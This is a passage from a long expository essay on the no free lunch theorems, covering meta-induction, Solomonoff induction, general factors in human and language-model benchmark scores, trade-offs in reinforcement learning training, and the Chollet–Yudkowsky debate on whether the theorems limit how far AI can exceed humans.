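Copying the leading rule is a poor version of the idea. If the bowls kept alternating, starting with a bad one, the second learner would be wrong every morning, while each simple rule would be right half the time. Wolpert says that the largest possible regret of a strategy like this shrinks as the rivals' scores get closer. The alternating bowls are a counterexample, because the two rules' scores never differ by more than one point, yet the regret grows by one error every two days.

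Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, agrees that imitating the best method isn't always optimal. His preferred version takes a weighted average of the methods' predictions. He concedes that it has a small regret in the short run and that, for some ways of scoring, this regret has the same average for all methods when environments are weighted equally. He thinks this regret is worth accepting for a method that does well in regular environments and avoids heavy losses in hostile ones.

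Schurz gives a different answer for the long run. If all infinite sequences are weighted equally, the sequences on which meta-induction beats inferior methods have a total probability of zero, so they don't affect the average. But there are uncountably many of these sequences, including an endless run of tasty bowls, and he argues that they are the only ones in which an intelligent method has any chance.

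The guarantee covers only the pool of methods whose predictions are available to the meta-inductivist, so "best" means best in that pool. Wolpert showed that anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation in some worlds, and Schurz answers that this is possible only because the winning method isn't in the pool. If it were, meta-induction would eventually match it. Wolpert also doubts that the guarantee is very relevant to science, where researchers compare only a few theories at a time and don't switch after every observation.

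### Guarantees relative to a model

Learning theory textbooks contain proofs that some standard procedures are better than others, which seems to contradict the claim that all learners perform equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve this by distinguishing a procedure from the learner that results when someone gives it a model.

Their main example is empirical risk minimization, which takes the data and a model (a set of candidate functions) and returns the candidate with the fewest errors on the data. In the puzzle with 19 inputs, it returns f(x) = x if the model is the straight lines, and the contrived rival if the model is the family of cubics that includes it. The guarantee is that, if the model isn't too rich and there are enough examples, the result will probably be nearly as good as the best candidate in the model. A procedure that returned the candidate with the *most* errors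 would have no such guarantee.

The no free lunch theorems apply to each combination of a procedure and a model, because neither can produce a prediction from data without the other. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) states the result in terms of justification: empirical risk minimization is justified relative to any suitable model, but no model is justified absolutely.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also reject Wolpert's demand that anyone who objects to equal weights defend other weights. In their view, it isn't clear what a probability distribution over all possible learning situations would mean, so Wolpert has to justify using one. They trace the demand to Hume, who assumed that induction needs a general principle that nature is regular. Some philosophers deny that it needs one and judge each inference by the local assumptions behind it.

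Learning theory's guarantees are compatible with the no free lunch theorems because they measure a procedure against the best hypothesis in a given class. They can rank procedures that use the same class, but they don't rank a person who chooses straight lines as the class against one who chooses cubics. A scale of intelligence often has to make that second kind of comparison, because a complete agent already has its assumptions built in.

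### No cleverest machine

One could try to remove the dependence on a pool by admitting every computable predictor. There are infinitely many, but they can be listed, so each can be given a positive weight. The resulting mixture has limited regret against each of them, but it isn't computable.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the argument in 1963, as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's search for a formal logic of induction. It uses a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of a predictor's guess. In Sterkenburg's version, the predictor gives each actual digit a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least one bit per digit, while a program that computes the sequence loses nothing. Therefore, no computable predictor has bounded regret against every computable predictor.

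Putnam concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine", and added that for any machine one can build another that learns everything the first can and more. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, develops this into a family of results that do not require weighting environments. In the simplest, a predictor guesses each successive digit of an infinite sequence and succeeds if it makes only finitely many errors.

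To construct a better predictor, Belot starts with any predictor and a list of sequences on which it fails. He then builds a second predictor designed for the list, and a third that switches between the first two whenever it makes an error. If either of the first two would eventually stop making errors on a sequence, the third eventually settles on one that does and stops switching. It therefore succeeds wherever the original does, and on the whole list as well.

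Under this standard, some predictors are better than others without any weighting of environments, but none is best. Leike and Hutter showed that no agent dominates another when all computable environments count. Their result doesn't carry over because their scores depend on early rewards, while eventual success doesn't depend on how long it takes for the errors to stop. Dominance still leaves some pairs of predictors unranked. If one predictor always gives the opposite answer to another, the two never succeed on the same sequence, so neither dominates the other.

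Belot also argues that a predictor fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on. After any finite string of digits, its predictions determine exactly one continuation on which it makes no more errors, so it succeeds on at most one infinite sequence per finite string. Since there are only countably many finite strings, it succeeds on only countably many of the uncountably many infinite sequences.

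A looser standard allows infinitely many errors as long as their share approaches zero. A predictor that always answers 1 then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, including all those with arbitrary digits at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 1s everywhere else. Belot shows that the set of sequences on which any given predictor succeeds is still "meagre", a term from topology that he explains with a game. Two players take turns adding digits to a sequence, and a set is meagre if the second player can always force the sequence out of it. Against any predictor, the second player can add as many wrongly predicted digits as there are digits so far. After each of these turns, at least half of all predictions have been wrong, so the share of errors does not approach zero.

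These comparisons of size don't indicate how often a predictor will fail in practice. The sequences in which the share of 1s approaches one half are also meagre, because the second player can keep adding long runs of 1s. But tossing a fair coin forever produces such a sequence with probability 1. A countable set can also contain every sequence of interest. If the predictor doesn't have to be computable, Belot's construction yields one that succeeds on every computable sequence.

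### Solomonoff induction as an ideal

Solomonoff induction is an attempt to avoid Putnam's argument by also admitting programs that may stop producing output at some point. This larger class contains a mixture that gives every member positive weight. A computer can approximate the probability the mixture gives to any sequence by running more and more programs, and the estimate never decreases.

Sterkenburg explains that this fails because a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and a ratio of two rising numbers can go up or down. Suppose the estimate is at first 0.04 for a sequence and 0.02 for the same sequence followed by a 1, so the predicted probability of a 1 is 0.5. If the first estimate rises to 0.05, the prediction falls to 0.4, and if the second then rises to 0.045, the prediction rises to 0.9. The predictions eventually converge, but there is no general way to tell how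 close they are to their limit. A user has to stop the calculation at some point, and if a program decides when, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, to which Putnam's argument applies.

Sterkenburg therefore concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. He also doubts that Solomonoff induction is useful as an ideal to approximate, because any computable method counts as an approximation of it, given a suitable reference machine and suitable limits on running time. For any two versions of Solomonoff induction, there are also sequences on which their predictions never come to agree. He thinks Occam's razor matters little to the proofs, because the guarantee comes from giving every member of the pool some weight, whether or not simpler ones get more. That leaves the advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and he thinks it is more helpful to study the inductive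 bias of each actual learner.

The objection is strongest against vague claims of approximation, because a specific approximation can have a specific guarantee. Ebtekar and colleagues describe one that runs all programs in parallel and gives each n-bit program prefix a 2^(−n) share of the computing time. It is competitive with every program that is both short and fast, but its slowdown relative to a program grows exponentially with that program's length. Matching a 100-bit program would take about 10^30 times as much computation.

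### Information vantage points

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity alone can't single out a predictor, since almost any preference counts as simplicity in some language. They propose favouring *accessible* predictors, an idea they take from Schurz. A predictor is accessible if a short program can produce it from what the learner already has.

Accessibility depends on context. One can specify the text of *Hamlet* by writing it out, by giving a compressed file to someone with the right software, or by giving a short download command to someone with an internet connection. For a reader who knows the play by heart, its name is enough. Ebtekar and colleagues call all the information a learner has its information vantage point. They formalize it as a universal computer with access to extra data q. For an AI program on an ordinary computer, q could be a snapshot of the computer's disks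 and the web, including interpreters for every programming language the program might use.

Let M_q(x) be the probability that a program chosen by coin tosses, with access to q, produces output that begins with x. This is Solomonoff induction from the vantage point q. The information that a further string p contains about x, beyond what is already in q, is

I_q(p : x) = log₂(M_(p,q)(x) / M_q(x))

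This is the number of bits by which access to p reduces the loss on x. Suppose x is the record of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and p lists the first 300 results. The loss is about 1,000 bits without p and about 700 with it, so p contains about 300 bits of information about x.

The theorem is that for any rival predictor with code p, and for any data x,

regret of M_q against the rival ≤ I_q(p : x) + c

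where the constant c depends only on the universal computer. A rival can win by a substantial margin only if its code already contains information about the data that the learner lacks.

The proof has two steps. If a program has access to p, a short instruction is enough to run the code in p, so M_p(x) is at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gives to x. The regret is therefore at most log₂(M_p(x)/M_q(x)) plus a constant. Dividing both probabilities by M_(p,q)(x) splits this logarithm into a difference:

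log₂(M_(p,q)(x)/M_q(x)) − log₂(M_(p,q)(x)/M_p(x)) = I_q(p : x) − I_p(q : x)

The last term is the information about the data that the learner has and the rival lacks. It can be negative by at most a constant, because a program can ignore extra data. Dropping this term gives the theorem.

This bound is sharper than the one for mixtures. If a rival's code includes a billion random digits unrelated to the data, its weight in the mixture is around 2^(−1,000,000,000), so the earlier bound would allow it to gain up to a billion bits. The new bound is close to zero because the random digits contain no information about x.

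A second theorem implies that an engineer who tries to invent a better rival can give it information she already has, but can't create more except by luck. Suppose she writes an r-bit program that generates the rival's code from q and coin tosses. On average, the code contains at most about r bits of information about the data beyond what q contains. Ignoring constants, the chance of exceeding that limit by 20 bits is about one in a million, the same as the chance of guessing 20 coin tosses.

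Ebtekar and colleagues present this as an answer to the no free lunch theorem for learning how to learn, which no appeal to past success can overcome. They don't claim that the world has any structure. M_q may predict badly, but if it does, every other accessible predictor also predicts badly or does better only by luck.

### Remaining choices and limits

The theorem defines a best predictor for each vantage point, and vantage points differ between learners. A learner with access to both p and q can beat one with only q by as much as p reveals about the data. As long as there is more to find out, there is a better vantage point, so the theorem doesn't yield a single highest level of prediction. One predictor might beat another by having more information or by making better use of it, and the theorem limits only the advantage from better use.

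Some dependence on the reference machine also remains, though it is weaker. If a learner has an interpreter for a language, programs in that language need only a pointer to the interpreter, so the difference between languages shrinks. But the universal computer determines which pointers are short. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that people could agree on a computer that is natural from the standpoint of physics and keeps the constants small, after which the exact choice would matter little. That is plausible for people who share most of their background, but the choice would rest on their agreement rather than on the theorem.

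Even with the computer and the information fixed, a learner can use past experience in two ways, which can lead to different predictions. Suppose it has seen a long run of 0s. If the run is part of the sequence being predicted, the probability of a 1 approaches zero as the run gets longer. If the run is stored in q and scoring starts afresh, the probability of a 1 stays above a fixed level however long the run is, because rivals are scored only on the new digits and a rival that always predicts 1 is a very short program. Each method has the guarantee under its own scoring. Continuing the sequence has the better guarantee for the total loss over many episodes.

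M_q is also uncomputable. Ebtekar and colleagues call it a formal optimum in the limit of infinite computing power and argue that no realistic alternative is substantially better. But M_q isn't realistic either, so the argument for comparing predictors only with accessible rivals also excludes M_q. Putnam's argument exposed this difficulty. For any predictor that can run, some rival that takes about the same time can beat it by an unlimited amount.

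The theorem holds for predictors that give probabilities and are scored by logarithmic loss, but it fails if they must choose 0 or 1 and the loss is the number of errors. If every digit in a sequence is the one to which M_q assigns the lower probability, M_q gets every digit wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. After a million digits the regret is at least 500,000 errors, although both are tiny programs with almost no information about the data.

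The two results are compatible because M_q's probabilities barely favor either digit here. M_q gives each actual digit a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least one bit per digit. But its total loss is at most a constant more than that of a predictor that always answers one half. Its probabilities must therefore stay very close to one half almost all the time, but when it has to choose a digit, even a tiny difference in probability can lead to a complete error. Such a sequence can't come from a computer program, and Ebtekar and colleagues consider it unnatural. They speculate that a version of the theorem may hold for other losses if it accounts for this kind of uncomputable information.

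The theorem also doesn't cover agents, which see only the results of the actions they take. More information helps an agent only if it covers the actions the agent hasn't tried. In prediction, one bit of information reduces loss by about one bit, but if the first pull of a lever determines all later rewards, one bit about which lever to pull can determine the entire score.

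## Whether rankings agree across the problems that occur

No ranking of agents holds in every environment, but one agent could still dominate another on the tasks people set, which are a tiny part of all possible tasks. Test scores indicate how close people and AI models come to this kind of dominance.

### General factors in human test scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between human ability tests at 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

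Psychologists summarize such scores with factor analysis or the closely related principal component analysis. The latter finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between test-takers as possible, called the first component. If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the first component explains this share of the variance:

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If every pair among ten tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component accounts for 55 percent of the variance. Ilić and Gignac report that the general factor in humans typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent.

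Even when scores on two tests are positively correlated, many pairs of people swap places from one test to the other. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, two randomly chosen people rank in opposite orders with probability arccos(r)/π, which is 33 percent when r is 0.5 and 14 percent when r is 0.9.

A general factor also doesn't prove there is one general ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews rival explanations, including Thomson's 1916 theory that different tests draw on overlapping samples of many abilities. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills that count equally, and each test uses a random 50 of them. Two tests then share 25 skills on average, so their scores have a correlation of about 0.5.

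### General factors in AI benchmark scores

Ilić and Gignac (2024) compared the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. All the correlations were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor explained 66 percent of the variance. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used a small number of capability dimensions to describe about 100 public models. They could predict from simpler benchmarks how well models such as GPT-4 would work as agents.

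Newer analyses have had similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor in 156 models, and Krakauer found a dominant first component in 19. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Fewer than a quarter of the possible scores were available, so they calculated the shares for smaller groups of models with complete scores.

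| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 42 | 4 | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 11 | 7 | 78% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 6 | 13 | 90% |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, because the methods differ and a short list of benchmarks raises the share. Even with four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would explain at least 25 percent of the variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a lower share, about half, for a more varied collection that includes computer use, video and research mathematics.

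Zeng and Papailiopoulos also used a model's scores on five benchmarks to estimate its other scores, with a median error of 3.9 points. Of the 133 benchmarks, 131 correlated positively with the first component.

A ranking can also be stable when the weights within a benchmark change. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of research problems in materials science, compared five general-purpose models on 10,000 random resamples of its problems, which amounts to reweighting them. GPT-6 Astra came first in 97 percent of the resamples. But random resampling rarely puts most of the weight on one kind of problem, so the models' order could still be different for someone who cares about only one kind.

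### Agreement among old and new models

These analyses mostly cover models of very different ages and sizes, which raises the correlations. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is its general ability plus a separate skill for that benchmark, and the separate skills have a standard deviation of 1 point. If general ability has a standard deviation of 3 points, two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.9. The model with lower general ability will then outscore the other on about one benchmark in 90,000 if they are 6 points apart in general ability, and on 36 percent of benchmarks if they are half a point apart.

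If the general ability of leading models had a standard deviation of only half a point, the correlation between benchmarks among them would fall to 0.2. So a large first component is good evidence that recent large models beat old small ones under almost any weighting of the benchmarks, but it is much weaker evidence about which of two leading models is better.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but it also warns that models released far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. In Krakauer's data, the first component of four benchmarks explained 92 percent of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64 percent among four models from late 2024 onwards. Four models are too few to establish a decline, and the first component must explain at least a third of the variance among any four models.

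### Reversals between benchmarks

Current models rank differently on different benchmarks. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) ranked five models on conversations in European languages and compared that ranking with four outside benchmarks. Of the ten possible pairs of models, two were in the opposite order on LMArena, where people vote for the better answer, three on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, four on Humanity's Last Exam and five on the web-search benchmark BrowseComp. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on five of the ten pairs on average, though five models are too few for a firm conclusion.

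Changing only the language can reverse the ranking of two models. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) compared six models used as judges in eight languages, and 7 of the 15 pairs changed order between languages. GPT-4o was 35.6 points ahead of GPT-5.4 in English and 11.3 points behind in Spanish. In a weighted average of these two languages, GPT-4o would rank higher whenever English had more than 24 percent of the weight.

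Some models rank more consistently across benchmarks than others. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked AI judges on three benchmarks, and only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were in the top three on all of them.

Some ranking reversals come from scoring rather than ability. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined two cybersecurity benchmarks that both ask models to rate software vulnerabilities and identify attackers. The benchmarks ranked ten models, and on each task they put more than a third of the pairs in a different order. Some models moved by up to five places. The benchmarks also extracted and scored answers differently. The first component in this audit still explained 95 percent of the variance, so even a very high share does not guarantee stable rankings.

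How models are trained before a test also affects whether their rankings agree. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) points out that developers increasingly use knowledge of evaluation tasks during training, which distorts comparisons between models. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) therefore gave 61 models the same training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them, and the rankings became much more consistent. Figures in a PaperNotes summary of the paper correspond to a drop from about 24 to 12 percent in the share of pairs of models ranked in opposite orders.

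However, preparing the models equally changes what the test measures. The ranking after equal preparation is closer to a comparison of how well models learn. Someone who wants to use a model as released needs the original ranking, which includes any advantage from earlier preparation.

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis separates models by their strengths. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. They were relatively good at acting as agents and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The component measures departures from a model's general level, so a strong model can have a weakness in this sense and still beat a weaker model on every benchmark.

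Krakauer's evidence of specialization needs similar care. After he removed the first component from scores on five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between them were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the component weighted the benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores had to add up to about zero. If the remaining scores vary about equally on each benchmark, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The individual correlations are more informative. Remaining scores on grade-school arithmetic were positively correlated with those on writing code, as were those on competition mathematics with those on graduate-level science.

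The clearest reversals involve narrow systems, which these analyses leave out. Epoch AI's example is AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Suppose it scores 1 on Go and 0 on everything else, while a language model scores 0.1 on Go and 0.7 on everything else. AlphaGo then has the higher average only if Go has more than about 44 percent of the weight. Few people would weight Go that heavily, but a Go player looking for a training partner might.

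### When reinforcement learning must make some prompts worse

Training can itself make a model's abilities uneven. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 public models on six benchmarks. Models tuned to follow instructions did better on abilities specific to an instruction-following benchmark and worse on those specific to MuSR, a benchmark of informal reasoning. This is a correlation among models that people chose to submit, so it doesn't prove that the tuning caused the loss.

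Liu's *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (October 2026) derives when such a loss is unavoidable in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. Trained models solve more problems on the first attempt, but the original model sometimes matches or overtakes them when both get many attempts.

Liu assumes that a language model picks among solution strategies with fixed probabilities wⱼ, which are the same for every prompt. If strategy j solves prompt x with probability qₓⱼ, the success rate on that prompt is

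pₓ = Σ wⱼ · qₓⱼ

where the sum runs over the strategies. Training changes only the wⱼ. They add up to 1, so one strategy can gain probability only if another loses it.

Suppose algebra solves the first of two prompts 80 percent of the time, drawing a diagram solves the second 40 percent of the time, and neither method ever solves the other prompt. Training raises the probability that the model uses algebra from 50 to 90 percent. If a single attempt solves prompt x with probability pₓ, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts solves it is 1 − (1 − pₓ)^k.

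| | First prompt | Second prompt | Average, one attempt | Average, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| After training | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

Liu proves that no change can raise the score on one prompt without lowering it on another if and only if some positive weights on the prompts give all strategies the same weighted score. In the example, these weights are 1/3 and 2/3, and both strategies score 0.27. Moving probability between tied strategies leaves the weighted score unchanged, so a gain on one prompt requires a loss on the other. Such weights always exist if each strategy solves some prompts that no other strategy solves.

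There is no trade-off if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every prompt, because training can simply move probability to it. Even if each strategy is the best at something, there may be no trade-off. In Liu's counterexample, three strategies have these success rates:

| | First strategy | Second strategy | Third strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| Second prompt | 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 |
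| Third prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A model that uses the first strategy 60 percent of the time and the second 40 percent succeeds on the three prompts at rates of 0.96, 0.94 and 0.5. Switching entirely to the third strategy gives 0.96, 0.96 and 1, so the success rate doesn't fall on any prompt.

The theorem depends on the strong assumptions that training never improves a strategy or adds a new one, and that the model can't match its strategy to the prompt. Liu also proves that the losses disappear if each prompt has its own independent probabilities and training follows the idealized update. A model that recognized which prompts call for algebra could therefore avoid the trade-off, as a switch between two specialists does.

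Liu claims in the subtitle that every gain in first-attempt success reduces success over many attempts. The proof also assumes that only strategies with below-average overall success can solve the hardest prompts. Published results for the model Qwen2.5-7B are mixed. On the benchmark Omni-MATH, the trained version scored 14.9 percentage points higher than the original with one attempt, but 0.8 points lower with 256. On MATH500, the trained version scored higher at every number of attempts tested.

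### Scale, shared data and the choice of benchmarks

Model size and release date explain some of the agreement between AI scores on different tasks, but not all of it. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found an average rank correlation of 0.64 across 19 reasoning tasks, which fell to 0.48 when he removed the part of each score that size predicted. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share of variance explained by his first component fell from 90 to 77 percent.

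The remaining agreement could still come from shared training data or from developers working on many skills at once. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one ability drives all scores, with a "contingent" world, in which developers improve each ability separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. The difference doesn't affect rankings on tasks researchers have already tested, but it matters for new tasks. In the deep world, the leading model will probably do well on new tasks too, while in the contingent world it may have no advantage until somebody trains it on them.

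People also choose the benchmarks, and not at random. Ilić and Gignac's collection had no spatial tests, and its three composites of domain-specific knowledge correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with one another. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the top models do badly on them. Benchmarks stop separating models once scores approach the maximum. For example, two Qwen models scored 94.8 and 94.9 percent on an older materials science test but were 18.7 points apart on *FrontierMat*.

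Agreement can't extend to all possible benchmarks. Any test of yes-or-no questions has a mirror test with the answer key reversed. If the models get no feedback and answer as before, their ranking on the mirror test is also reversed. A collection that contained every test and its mirror would have as many negative correlations as positive ones. People want correct answers, so they don't set mirror tests, and the agreement between benchmarks therefore depends partly on what people want from AI.

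### What a fair test would sample

A fair test would draw tasks at random from a defined population, such as the jobs people give to one another or to AI systems. Researchers would decide how much each task counts before seeing any scores. They would include specialized systems and compare models of similar age, since including old, weak models makes agreement look stronger. They would also repeat each run and use the same scoring rules throughout, to avoid mistaking noise or formatting for differences in ability.

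The sample should include tasks that no developer has prepared for. Epoch AI proposes checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that models haven't seen in training still follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Newly invented tasks would help, as long as they weren't just variations on old ones.

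Winning every task in such a test wouldn't prove that a system is better under every weighting. If a system won on all of 300 randomly drawn tasks, researchers could be 95 percent confident that it would lose on no more than about 1 percent of the tasks in the population. Someone who worked only on the tasks it loses could still have good reason to rank it second.

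## Whether the theorems limit how far AI can exceed humans

Some critics of the idea of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost everything, cite the no free lunch theorems. François Chollet, who created the neural network software Keras, did so in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI slightly better than humans at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one still, until machines far exceed humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

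### Chollet's argument

In the passages Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet starts from the theorem that "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems". He infers that there is no general intelligence, and that we can understand an intelligence only in relation to a specific problem. In his view, a Go program is specialized in Go, an octopus in being an octopus, and a human in being human. Chollet doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, because the brain has built-in expectations about having hands, a mouth, and eyes on a moving head.

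If a mind depends this much on its body, upbringing and surroundings, improving the brain alone won't achieve much. Chollet compares this to speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory. He thinks the environment is currently the bottleneck, since people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. He also thinks most human problem-solving ability lies in books, computers and other people. He therefore expects AI to improve at a roughly steady pace, as part of civilization.

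The theorem supports only the beginning of this argument. The later claims, that the environment is a bottleneck and that better brains would do little to widen it, are about the actual world.

### Predicting coins in an orderly universe

Yudkowsky replies that the theorem hardly matters in a universe where the future's relation to the past can be described compactly. In such a universe, some learners are more general than others, which he illustrates with two rules for predicting coin tosses. One always gives heads a probability of 0.73, while the other, Laplace's rule of succession, starts at one half and adjusts to the results.

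The table shows how many bits each rule loses over 1,000 tosses, so lower numbers are better.

| Heads in 1,000 tosses | Always 0.5 | Always 0.73 | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 730 | 1,000 | 841 | 846 |
| 70 | 1,000 | 1,789 | 372 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 1,172 | 1,005 |

The specialized rule is 5 bits better than Laplace's when the coin suits it and more than 1,400 bits worse when heads are rare. Laplace's rule is never more than 10 bits worse than the best fixed probability for the sequence. Its generality has a small disadvantage. Averaged over all possible sequences, the rule loses about 4 bits more than always answering one half.

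A person is more general than Laplace's rule because a person can notice that heads and tails alternate, while the rule keeps giving each a probability of about one half. Yudkowsky places Solomonoff induction above both. His ordering is informal and covers environments "of the sort that the real world is liable to generate", so it also depends on how environments are weighted.

Yudkowsky treats the octopus body as a question of how quickly a brain can adapt. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like a rule that always puts the chance of heads at 0.73, or like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted, which also starts at 0.73. If only 7 percent of later tosses were heads, the Laplace estimate would fall to 0.13 after 1,000 tosses and 0.077 after 10,000. He adds that people have learned to fly aircraft, which evolution didn't prepare them for. He agrees that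 any general learner needs some experience of a specific problem, but this doesn't determine whether it needs three days or three decades.

### Arguments that would also rule out humans

AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, argues that artificial general intelligence has to work in only one universe, and that the theorems haven't stopped humans from using that universe's structure for research and development.

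Yudkowsky asks why Chollet's argument doesn't show that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, since chimpanzees are also specialized and part of a larger system. Humans are much more capable than chimpanzees, so the argument can't rule out a similar lead of machines over humans.

This reply refutes the inference from the theorem but is less conclusive against the claim about bottlenecks. Chollet calls a smart human raised in the jungle "but a hairless ape", and he can say that humans overtook chimpanzees by accumulating culture over thousands of years, which is the slow process he describes.

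Yudkowsky responds with the example of AlphaGo Zero. After three days of playing against itself, without studying human games, the program surpassed all the knowledge of Go that human players had built up over many generations. He also mentions an online chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players led by four chess masters, which suggests that adding more minds isn't always as good as having a better one.

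A computer can play out a game of Go exactly and find out at once who won, but many problems don't allow this. A trial of a new drug, for example, has to wait to see how patients respond. How much such delays would slow down a very capable AI is a serious question, but the no free lunch theorems have no bearing on it.

### Trade-offs in evolution

Another argument compares intelligence with biological fitness. The fur that keeps a polar bear alive in the Arctic would endanger it in the Sahara, and no organism is the fittest everywhere. The argument holds that, in the same way, any change to a mind that helps with some problems must hurt with others. On this view, a mind better than humans at everything would be a free lunch, and specialists would outcompete any generalist.

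The premise that getting better at one kind of problem requires getting worse at another is true only of agents already at the limit of what is possible. Suppose an agent's scores on two kinds of problem, x and y, can take any values from 0 to 1 for which x² + y² ≤ 1. An agent that scores 0.6 and 0.8 can improve on one kind only by getting worse at the other, but one that scores 0.3 and 0.4 could double both scores. Without evidence that humans are near the boundary, the argument doesn't establish a limit on how far AI can exceed them.

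Liu's simulations of language model training show a similar contrast. In all 1,000 cases where each strategy solved problems that no other could, any gain required a loss, but this was not true in the 500 cases built around a strategy nearly as good as the specialists.

Evolution is also a poor guide to where the boundary lies. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection never produced steel bones, because no series of small, useful changes leads to them, yet engineers build with steel. Human brains also had to grow from a single cell and run on the food our ancestors could find.

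*Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), by Wolpert and Macready, argues that the original no free lunch result applies to typical biological evolution, as long as the same combination of strategies and population sizes never recurs. The result averages over all possible laws for how populations grow or shrink, given what the organisms do. Across all these laws, every way of changing strategies, such as different kinds of mutation, performs equally well on average. But organisms on Earth evolve under one set of laws, and the equal average doesn't imply that a gain in one habitat must reduce fitness in another.

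### How high the ceiling is

Chollet is right that the highest possible score depends on which environments count, but this doesn't establish whether the highest possible score in the actual world is close to human level. When all problems have equal weight, humans achieve the highest possible score, but so does someone who guesses at random. For other weightings, the theorems generally don't determine the highest possible score or the human score, so if humans average 0.5, the highest possible score could be 0.55 or 0.99.

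Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy to conclude that AI is not much to worry about because its intelligence is limited. He compares it to a supernova, whose heat is finite but still too great for any protective suit.

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) makes the dependence on tasks explicit. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account the range of tasks, the system's built-in knowledge and its experience. In a later post, quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which at some point brings only marginal gains. Towell agrees that intelligence isn't an unbounded quantity like height, but thinks the post is mostly wrong.

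The coin examples show how Chollet could be right and what he would still have to establish. With 730 heads in random order, Laplace's rule is within 5 bits of the best fixed probability, so there is little room for improvement. With perfectly alternating heads and tails, its loss is about 1,005 bits, and a learner that spotted the pattern early could avoid nearly all of it. How close humans are to the best possible learner may therefore vary greatly from task to task. Even a machine no better than humans at turning experience into skill could acquire far more skill by reading a thousand times as much.

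### Mathematics beyond the human record

Machines surpassed the best humans at chess and Go long ago, and in 2026 they surpassed the best mathematicians on some of the most famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Mukunda, 2026) notes that the greatest mathematicians had been failing to solve this problem since the 1930s.

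On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and of a more general version. He had found it with Anthropic's Claude. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the proof fills 175,187 files and about 17 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Four machine checks, one using an independently written checker, found no errors.

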